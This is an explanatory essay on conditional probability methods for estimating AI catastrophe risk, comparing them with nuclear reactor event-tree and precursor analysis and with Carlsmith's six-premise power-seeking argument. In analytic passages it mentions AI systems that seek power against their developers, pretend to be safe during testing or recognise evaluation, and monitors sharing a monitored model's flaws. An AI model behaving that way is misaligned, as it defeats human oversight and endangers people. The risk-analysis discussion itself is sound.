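# Conditional risk analysis for AI: under what conditions catastrophic risk rises or falls

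## What a single probability of AI catastrophe leaves out

Conditional risk analysis of artificial intelligence (AI) means choosing a condition, such as a race between AI developers, and estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is with and without it. Most public discussion instead uses a single overall probability that AI causes a catastrophe, with no conditions stated. Researchers and commentators often call this p(doom). A plainer name is the headline probability.

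"Catastrophe" covers harms of very different sizes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. Its historical examples include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. It reserves "existential" for outcomes from which humanity could never regain its full potential, such as extinction, permanent loss of power to AI systems, or a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give 20% to a catastrophe and 1% to an existential catastrophe, so an estimate means little unless the forecaster specifies which one it covers.

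### Two analysts with the same number

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Mathematicians write P(C|s) for the probability of a catastrophe C given a state of the world s, and define it as the probability that both occur divided by the probability of s. The headline probability P(C) then follows from the law of total probability:

P(C) = P(C|s₁)P(s₁) + P(C|s₂)P(s₂) + … = Σ P(C|s)P(s)

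The overall probability of AI catastrophe can be calculated by dividing the possibilities into states that don't overlap and together cover every case. Each state contributes its own risk of catastrophe multiplied by the probability of that state, so very different combinations of risks and probabilities can add up to the same total.

Suppose two analysts consider how the risk of AI catastrophe depends on a race in which developers skimp on safety work to beat each other to market. (Grey and Segerie count race dynamics among their "risk amplifiers", pressures that make every other AI risk more likely and more severe.) Analyst A gives the race a 50% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 18% if it happens and 2% if it does not. Analyst B thinks the race makes no difference and puts the risk at 10% either way. A's overall probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 2% = 10%. B's is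 also 10%, whatever chance B gives the race.

In a survey, both would give the same 10% estimate. But A thinks ending the race would cut the risk to 2%, assuming the race causes the extra danger and does not merely accompany it, while B would consider the same effort wasted. A also has a reason to find out whether a race is coming, since the answer would move A's estimate to 18% or 2%, while B's would stay at 10%.

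Headline probabilities can also differ when analysts agree on the conditional risks. Suppose a third analyst accepts both of A's conditional risks but thinks a race is 90% likely. That analyst's headline probability is 16.4%, well above A's, but the two would back the same policy on races for the same reasons.

Real estimates can have this structure. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, puts the existential risk from AI over the coming century at about 10%. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *#72* (2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he split this figure into about a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do. In this estimate, the risk is zero if nobody builds it. Someone who accepts both numbers and then becomes convinced that such systems will be built this century should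 move from 10% to 20%, even though their view of how dangerous the systems are hasn't changed.

### What a conditional statement has to specify

"AI is more dangerous if there is a race" is a conditional claim, but nobody could ever check it. A usable version has five parts:

- The harm, for example the deaths of a tenth of the world's population in an event that could not have happened without AI.
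- The date by which the harm occurs, say the end of 2050. Without a date, readers will supply their own, and a longer period allows more risk.
- The condition, for example that at least two leading developers release a model after less safety testing than their own published policies require.
- A rule for deciding whether the condition held, which says who judges, when, and on what evidence.
- The baseline, meaning the risk against which the analyst measures the effect of the condition, and what that risk assumes about everything else.

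The baseline is probably the hardest of these to specify for AI. A reader made this point in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. An analyst can estimate asteroid risk by leaving out human activity, and climate risk by assuming that nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building a product people want. The commenter concluded that this makes the probabilistic approach useless, which seems too strong. An analyst can use present conditions as the baseline ("safety spending stays at its current share of research budgets") as long as the estimate includes that assumption explicitly. But two analysts who use different baselines without stating them will misunderstand each other's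 estimates.

Some forecasters already answer questions in roughly this form. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how that would affect society, if each of several hypothetical results occurred. The purpose was to learn how to interpret measurements of AI's ability to do AI research, and where experts disagree most about them. The sample is small, but the design ties each forecast to something that evaluators could later observe.

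### Measuring how much a condition matters

The simplest measure is the difference between the two conditional risks, which for analyst A is 18% − 2% = 16 percentage points. Another is the risk ratio, 18% / 2% = 9, which means A thinks a race makes catastrophe nine times as likely. If A has overstated both risks tenfold, and the right figures are 1.8% and 0.2%, the ratio is still 9 but the difference falls to 1.6 percentage points.

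Unlike these two measures, Ord's depends on how likely the condition is. His book The Precipice (2020) defines an existential risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor as anything that decreases it. A risk factor need not be able to destroy humanity by itself. To measure a factor's effect, Ord compares the world as it stands with a world that lacks the factor. His main example is war between great powers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that guaranteeing no such war this century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he puts the total at one in six, the reduction would be about one in sixty, or a little over a percentage point, which is far more than the risk he attributes to asteroids.

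For a factor F that is either present or absent, Ord's comparison comes to:

P(C) − P(C|not F) = P(F) × [P(C|F) − P(C|not F)]

This is the plain difference multiplied by the chance that the factor occurs. For analyst A it is 0.5 × 16 = 8 points. The button matters because it represents changing the world. An estimate can also fall when people merely learn that a danger was smaller than they had feared, as Ord says of the climate's sensitivity to emissions.

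A large risk ratio can add very little risk overall, as some rough numbers Ord tried out on the podcast show. Suppose extreme warming has a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would multiply the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic by ten. Ord puts that pandemic risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so the added risk is 1/20 × 9/10,000, or less than 1 in 20,000. He also suggested that the ordinary strain of climate change on governments and international institutions might raise the biggest risks, such as AI, by a tenth. If the risk from AI is 10%, that adds about one percentage point, roughly two hundred times as much as in the pandemic example, though the risk ratio is only 1.1.

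Contributions measured this way do not add up to the total risk, because factors overlap. If great-power war is dangerous partly because it would push countries into reckless AI development, then removing war also removes some of the danger that an analyst would attribute to recklessness. Removing recklessness afterwards would then reduce the risk by less than removing it first. Ord also worried that his concept makes it easy to relabel any good cause as work on existential risk, since better education and many other things that people already favour are plausibly security factors.

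### A forecast that lost its condition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how easily a summary can omit a condition that was in the question. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. For the survey, AGI would count as having arrived when more than half the panel agreed that it existed.

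The panel's median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. The panel also estimated when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The heading over these results mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A reader who stops there will conclude that the panel saw an even chance of AGI by 2050, even though that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100.

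The even chance applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. The chance by 2050 with no condition attached is:

P(by 2050) = P(by 2050 | before 2100) × P(before 2100) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

The same step turns 25% by 2039 into 20%, and 75% by 2065 into 60%. If the unconditional chance rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047, so their unconditional chance by 2047 is also nearer 40% than 50%.

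This is only approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the individual products. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 90%, and the chance of arrival by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 50%, 90% and 10%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the forecasters' own products are 25%, 72% and 9%, with a median of 25%. Calculating an exact figure would require each panelist's pair of answers.

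### How far headline estimates spread

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe itself differ far more. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

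AI researchers' survey answers vary even more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports 1,321 researchers' answers to a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk then asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question.

| Who answered | Harm | Deadline | Median | Spread |
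| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Middle half: 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half: near 0% to 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 5% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| Language models, November 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 10% | Middle 90%: 3.5% to 15.8% |

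The language models agree with one another much more than people do, but their agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo training data, including published polls of experts, and choices developers made in aligning the models. In total, 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. More expensive models gave higher figures, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end, and Kauk leaves open whether that reflects any understanding of what AI systems can do. The question also specifies no date or condition, so an answer of 10% could mean a 10% danger from systems that will certainly exist or a 50% danger from systems that have a 20% chance of existing.

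The wording of a question also affects the estimates people give. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical forum post, describes a survey that the Institute published in 2023 on human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave the odds of events such as lightning strikes as examples. The question's format therefore changed the answer by a factor of 750,000. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that each figure in his own table of risks could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that would mean anything from about 3% to 30%, a tenfold range that is small compared with the difference in the survey.

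### Whether conditioning answers the unreliability objection

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard such numbers when making policy, though they don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise. They argue that a state owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and that a probability can provide one in only three ways.

A probability of AI catastrophe can be based on past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's judgment. Car insurers use past cases, but nothing like human extinction from AI has happened before. Scientists can use theory to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones because they know how the frequency of impacts varies with size, but no comparable model covers technological progress and governance. A forecaster's judgment can be backed by a good record on other questions.

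The essay's most original argument is against the last of these. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, with the true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Their scores differ only on the 1% of events below that floor, where the penalty for overstating is tiny. With a floor of ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell from their scores who is better grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic scoring rule and as 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, another standard measure of accuracy. For ε = 1%, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule or a trillion under the Brier score, too many for any track record to expose the error.

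This argument is convincing for disputes about risks well below 1%, but weaker for higher risks. With a floor of 10%, the same formula gives about ten thousand forecasts under the logarithmic rule, which is a lot but not unreasonable for a large tournament. At that level, the harder problem is the one about past cases, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting superintelligent machines.

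Splitting a headline probability into conditional steps does little to reduce the guesswork in the weakest step. Of Ord's two figures, the 50% concerns a technological milestone, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can show skill at predicting tightly defined milestones. The 20% concerns losing control of something that has never existed, and it has no more past cases or theory to support it than the overall 10% had. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasoning from the 2022 tournament and found no quantitative models, especially where forecasters considered bad outcomes "conditional on developing powerful AI".

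Still, some decisions can be made without a headline probability. A government deciding whether to discourage a race mainly needs to know whether a race raises the risk and roughly how much. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts run high because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up the subject. If that inflates A's 18% and 2% by the same factor, the risk ratio is still 9. But it may not inflate them equally, since someone who has spent years warning about races could overstate the 18% but not the 2%. If the policy is expensive, the government also needs to know the absolute level of risk, because a ninefold increase from one in a million would justify very little.

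Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which avoids the need for most of these estimates. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This is a conditional claim, because it compares the risk with restrictions to the risk without them. As another commenter on the essay objected, the uncertainty that undermines the forecasts should also undermine this claim. They left the argument for it to a later essay. That argument has to be about how restrictions would change the risk, which no single probability of catastrophe, high or low, could settle.

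## How nuclear engineers calculate risk along an accident sequence

Nuclear engineers estimated the risk of an accident that had never happened by splitting it into conditional steps. The founding example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). When it came out, American commercial reactors of the type it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. But pumps, valves and operators had failed many times, and the study calculated how often such failures would combine to melt a core.

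### One accident, step by step

Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat. Without cooling, the fuel eventually melts. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling water once a century on average, or 0.01 times a year. It has two backup pumps, A and B. Either can cool the core alone, and each fails 1% of the time when needed.

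An event tree traces what can happen next. It starts from the initiating event, here the loss of cooling water, and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails, until every path ends in safe shutdown or core damage. Multiplying along a path gives its frequency:

frequency of core damage = frequency of initiating event × P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

Both probabilities are also conditional on the initiating event having occurred. If A's failure doesn't change the probability that B fails, the answer is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million per year.

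Now suppose that a tenth of pump failures come from a cause that disables both pumps, such as the loss of an electricity supply they share. Both pumps then fail from the shared cause 0.1% of the time, and each fails for reasons of its own 0.9% of the time. The chance of losing both is:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

Multiplying this by 0.01 gives about 1.1 core-damage accidents per 100,000 years, roughly eleven times the earlier answer. Each pump is as reliable as before, but the chance that B fails once A has failed has risen from 1% to 10.8%.

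| Path after losing normal cooling | Outcome | Per million years, independent pumps | Per million years, a tenth of failures shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A works | Safe shutdown | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| A fails, B works | Safe shutdown | 99 | 89 |
| A fails, B fails | Core damage | 1 | 10.8 |

Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it limits how much adding equipment improves safety. If the pumps failed independently, a third identical pump would cut the estimated frequency a hundredfold. But if the shared cause disables all three, the third pump only reduces the frequency from 10.8 to about 10 per million years.

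The failure probabilities come from fault trees. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) explain in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that an event tree runs forward from a starting event, while a fault tree runs backward from a failure to everything that could have caused it. Pump A might fail because its motor does not start (0.4%), a valve stays shut (0.3%), a maintenance crew left it disconnected (0.2%) or its power supply is dead (0.1%). Any one of these is enough, so an "or" gate joins them, and because the probabilities are small, the total is close to their sum, 1%. Cooling is lost completely only if pumps A and B both fail, so an "and" gate joins the two failures.

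If both pumps use the same power supply, it appears under both branches. Write a and b for each pump's own faults and c for the dead supply. The logic then simplifies:

(a or c) and (b or c) = c or (a and b)

A supply failure alone can therefore disable both pumps. An analyst who treats the two branches as independent will miss this and multiply 1% by 1%.

Real plants have shared causes that are harder to spot than a common power supply. In 1975, resin beads leaked from a water-treatment unit at the Kewaunee plant and clogged the strainers of all its emergency feedwater pumps, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Having both electric and steam-driven pumps protects against a power failure but not against dirty water. At Salem in 1983, both breakers that should have automatically shut down the reactor jammed in the same way, and did so again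 three days later. A shared cause can also link the initiating event to the backups. At the Cooper plant in 1977, after an unrelated fault had disabled the alternate power supply, a blown fuse cut normal power to the controls of both the main feedwater system and one of the backup cooling pumps.

### Estimating a core melt before one had happened

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the *Reactor Safety Study*. His team used event trees to define thousands of accident paths. They estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors they expected by 1980. They thought most melts would harm few people or none. They put the chance of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people in a given year at one in a million, about the same as for a meteorite.

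The executive summary gave these accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, which would put the probability of a core melt between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. Critics attacked the study's data, calculations and comparisons with other dangers. In 1977 the NRC asked seven outside reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, to assess it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group.

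Lewis and colleagues called the event-tree and fault-tree method sound and said the NRC should use it more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it greatly understated the uncertainty. Some of the data were too thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the treatment of common-cause failure was inadequate. Other errors overstated the risk. For example, the study gave no credit for operators improvising during an accident, although operators had recently saved a reactor that way. The group also doubted the claim that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. They thought any such calculation would always be open to revision, because no analyst can prove that a tree includes every path.

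Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* accepted this verdict only in part. It argued that the 1975 average was most likely 12 times too high, but it agreed with the Lewis Committee's main criticism, judging the error bars 13 times too small.

In March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The previous autumn, Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with large commercial reactors. If the chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of one in that time was 1.5%, or 7.5% at the top of the claimed range. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, but this one supports those who thought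 the error range was too narrow.

The study was better at identifying which accidents mattered most. Rasmussen's team had ranked routine disturbances, small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Three Mile Island combined all three. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this ranking. The ranking could have guided safety work even if the overall probability was wrong by a factor of ten.

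### Calculating how close an incident came

A similar incident had occurred before the accident. In September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reduced the flow of feedwater, and a relief valve of the same kind opened nine times and then stuck open. The core was not damaged. In its list of serious incidents, the NRC estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that this event would have ended in core damage.

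Lewis and colleagues had urged the NRC to analyse such incidents with the same models it used for hypothetical accidents. The NRC set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). The programme's main output is the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given that the observed incident occurred.

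Plant owners must report certain incidents to the NRC, and a first screening removes about 85% of the reports. For the more serious of the rest, an analyst adjusts that plant's risk model to match the incident. The analyst counts equipment that failed as failed, but leaves equipment that worked at its normal probability of failure, because it might have failed on another day. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of the remaining paths to core damage.

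In the two-pump example, suppose the reactor loses its normal cooling and pump A fails, but pump B works. The initiating event and A's failure now each have a probability of 1, because they happened. The remaining risk is B's chance of failing, which is 1% if the pumps are independent and 10.8% if a tenth of failures are shared. Nobody was harmed, but only pump B prevented a disaster, and the incident's estimated seriousness depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about common causes.

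When equipment is broken but no accident occurs, the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If pump A is broken for a month, the chance of losing normal cooling during that month is 0.01/12. If the pumps fail independently, the broken pump adds about 8 in a million to the probability of core damage.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a web page last updated in 2025, gives three thresholds: one in a million for a precursor, 1 in 10,000 for an important precursor and 1 in 1,000 for a significant precursor. The month-long pump failure would therefore be a precursor but not an important one. The threshold for a precursor may be higher for events that force a reactor to shut down, which keeps routine shutdowns out of the count.

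NRC puts the conditional core damage probability for the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama at 0.4, far above the highest threshold. The fire started when an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks in a wall ignited a cable seal. It destroyed cables serving two reactors and knocked out all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling, but operators saved the core by improvising with pumps meant for other purposes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, NRC originally reported a 39% likelihood of core damage if another fire disabled that much equipment. The figure does not account for how often such fires happen. If one occurred every 1,000 reactor-years, the risk would be 4 in 10,000 per reactor-year, eight times what Rasmussen's team estimated for core melts from all causes.

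NRC's list of significant precursors, complete to July 2024, has no entry after 2002. That year, inspectors at Davis-Besse found a badly damaged reactor vessel lid and other faults, which together had raised the probability of core damage by 0.006. Two decades without another such event is encouraging, but each estimate covers only the hazards in the plant model. Half a century after the Browns Ferry fire, most of NRC's models still did not include fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts had to assess those separately.

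### Earthquakes, and causes that strike everything at once

Earthquakes threaten every part of a plant at the same moment. Engineers handle this by separating two questions. Seismologists estimate how often the ground at the site will shake at each level of strength. Structural engineers estimate how likely each component is to fail at that level, which they call its fragility. The frequency of failure is then:

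Σ (frequency of shaking at level a) × P(failure | shaking at level a)

This is the same sum over states of the world that produces a headline probability. A component's fragility is its probability of failure at a given level of shaking, a. A common formula for it is P(failure | a) = Φ(ln(a/m)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the level of shaking at which the component has an even chance of failing, and σ measures the uncertainty around that level. The table uses invented earthquake frequencies and a pump with m = 0.8 g and σ = 0.4, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

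| Strength of shaking | Frequency | Chance the pump fails | Pump failures per million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 g | 1 in 1,000 years | 0.03% | 0.3 |
| 0.4 g | 1 in 10,000 years | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| 1.0 g | 1 in 100,000 years | 71% | 7.1 |

The rarest earthquake causes more than half of the failures. Because the calculation is split this way, new geological evidence changes only the second column, and a test on a shaking table changes only the third.

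Conditioning on the strength of the earthquake also helps with common causes. It makes it more reasonable to treat two pumps as independent, because the shaking that links their failures is already in the condition. Squaring the failure chance in each row and redoing the sum gives about 5 double failures per million years, compared with about 12 failures for one pump. The second pump therefore cuts the risk by only a little more than half, and by less if the pumps share a design flaw.

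In March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded the emergency generators and the switchgear that distributed their power. Only one generator on the site could still supply electricity, and three reactors melted down. The risk of losing the generators depended on the chance of a wave high enough to flood them. An analyst who instead gave each of a dozen generators a 1% chance of failing and multiplied would have put the chance of losing them all at one in a trillion trillion. Fukushima also showed that a shared cause can affect several reactors, so a risk calculated per reactor is little help in estimating the chance of several melting down together. At Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres away, one line from the grid survived the same disaster, and staff brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown.

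### What reactors have that AI systems lack

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how far methods like these could work for AI. They take the *Reactor Safety Study* as an inspiration but think its methods need a lot of adaptation. The lack of past AI catastrophes cannot fully explain why, since Rasmussen's team had no core melts to learn from either. But his team was studying a machine made of known parts and had records of how often those parts failed.

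An AI model has no equivalent of the pump. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that developers "grow" a model by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, rather than assembling it from components that people designed and can interpret one by one. They have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. A fault tree could cover what developers design around the model, such as access controls and shutdown procedures, but it would have to treat the model itself as a single component with an unknown failure rate.

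Test results don't fill the gap well. Jackson and colleagues treat AI benchmarks as evidence that a capability exists, not as a measure of how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Their experts also worried that a model may recognise when it is being evaluated. A pump runs the same way whether or not it is being tested, so its test record is a much more direct guide to its performance in real use.

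A reactor's design also limits the accidents analysts have to consider. Rasmussen's team could reason that a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel, and work backward from there. Jackson and colleagues see no comparable required event for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings. They slightly overstate the contrast, since the reviewers in 1978 doubted that the reactor analysis was complete, and most plant models still omit some fires. But a reactor analyst who misses a path still knows which event it must lead to, while an AI analyst may not have thought of the harm at all. The workshop's experts concluded that many current AI risk estimates are lower bounds, which makes them useful for comparing safeguards but poor evidence that a system is safe.

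Common causes may be the most serious problem. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. The same problem applies to any estimate that multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's chain of conditions for an AI catastrophe and the models of AI-aided cyberattacks. Checking for common causes is laborious, because five parameters have 10 pairs that could be linked and ten have 45. Safeguards can share causes too. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may have the same flaws, much as two pumps can fail together when they draw on the same dirty tank. Attackers also change tactics when a defence works, unlike the physical causes of failure in a nuclear plant.

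AI developers could still borrow part of the method. Lewis and colleagues recommended drawing the trees even where data were missing, as long as analysts stated the limits of their knowledge and did not assign numbers to what they could not quantify. Jackson and colleagues likewise think building a model is useful before anyone adds probabilities, because it exposes assumptions and shows which steps an attacker cannot skip.

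Precursor analysis would be harder to copy because it needs reliable reports of near-misses, which Jackson and colleagues say are poorly documented for AI. Their experts suggested legal protection for companies that disclose problems, and a neutral body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation. But even a full record of incidents would not be enough to calculate a conditional probability of catastrophe. After Browns Ferry, the NRC could work out what else would have had to fail for the core to melt because it had a model of the plant.

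## Multiplying conditional steps to estimate AI risk

The best-known step-by-step estimate of AI risk follows a single path through an event tree, but its probabilities are one person's judgments. Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The report sets out six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

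### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about systems he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what power over people would let it do. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system whose goals differ from its developers' may have a reason to seek power.

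| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product | Final total if this premise were certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
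| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The 65% for the first premise is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised tools, with no overall planning, might do most of the useful work. He found the third premise much harder to judge. He expects that building a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances would be very difficult, but developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually face. Testing should also expose many dangerous systems before release, unless they successfully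 pretend to be safe.

For the fourth premise, he weighs the strong incentives to avoid such expensive mistakes against the likelihood that some developers will be reckless and others will feel pressure to keep up. He gives the fifth premise only 40%, because a trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than disempowering everyone.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system that somebody built out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. If the six figures are right, the product is therefore a lower bound. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but left the six figures in the report unchanged.

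Making a premise certain divides the total by that premise's probability, so the third and fifth premises, which have the lowest probabilities, could raise it the most. Certainty about either one would raise the total to 12.8%, and certainty about both would raise it to 32%. A reader in 2026 may well be more confident of the first two premises than Carlsmith was in 2021, but certainty about both would raise the total only to 9.9%. His later estimate is higher than that, which implies that he became more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, or about catastrophes outside the six.

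When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

### Why each step must assume the earlier ones

Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, and each is more likely if governments and companies handle AI badly. An analyst gives bad handling a 50% chance. Each failure has a 70% chance of happening if AI is handled badly and a 10% chance if it is handled well, and in either case the failures are independent of each other.

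Considered in isolation, each failure has a 40% chance, and multiplying the three gives 6.4%. The correct answer is:

0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 17.2%

The correct conditional probabilities are 40%, 62.5% and 68.8%. They rise because each failure is evidence that people are handling AI badly, which makes the next failure more likely. Multiplying the isolated figures wrongly treats the failures as independent, like estimating the chance that two pumps both fail while ignoring the power supply they share.

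In a shorter version of his argument, Carlsmith leaves out the premise about incentives and lowers the probability of the third premise from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. Given his 80% probability of strong incentives, the two figures imply that the third premise has only a 15% probability where incentives are weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%).

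An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, governments might act, which would reduce the chance of complete disempowerment. The probability of the fifth premise should therefore be higher than it would be in isolation if the damage mostly shows that AI is out of control, and lower if it mostly provokes a response.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

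Even people who know they should condition on earlier steps often don't do it enough. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and about 2% overall. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online encyclopedia article, points out that Trump had passed four of the stages by late March. On Silver's figures he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. The original 2% may have been defensible. The mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed the first four stages would still have at most a 50% chance at each of the last two.

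Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. He blames it on weak conditioning, overlooking other routes to the same outcome, and a preference for middling probabilities. Anyone who avoids probabilities near 100% can make almost any event look unlikely by listing enough steps. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should estimate probabilities this way.

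One of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that he had conditioned every step on the earlier ones, though he agrees that it is hard to imagine a surprising series of events and fully absorb what it would imply. He adds that businesses routinely predict sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step of a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure. Unlike those businesses, Carlsmith had no data from which to measure the probability of each step.

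Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* If an analyst tries to look reasonably uncertain at every step, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps. That is 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for his three-premise version, and his 5% estimate lies between them. Carlsmith replied that three premises are close to the minimum, because AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He said reasonable people can doubt each of these for different reasons.

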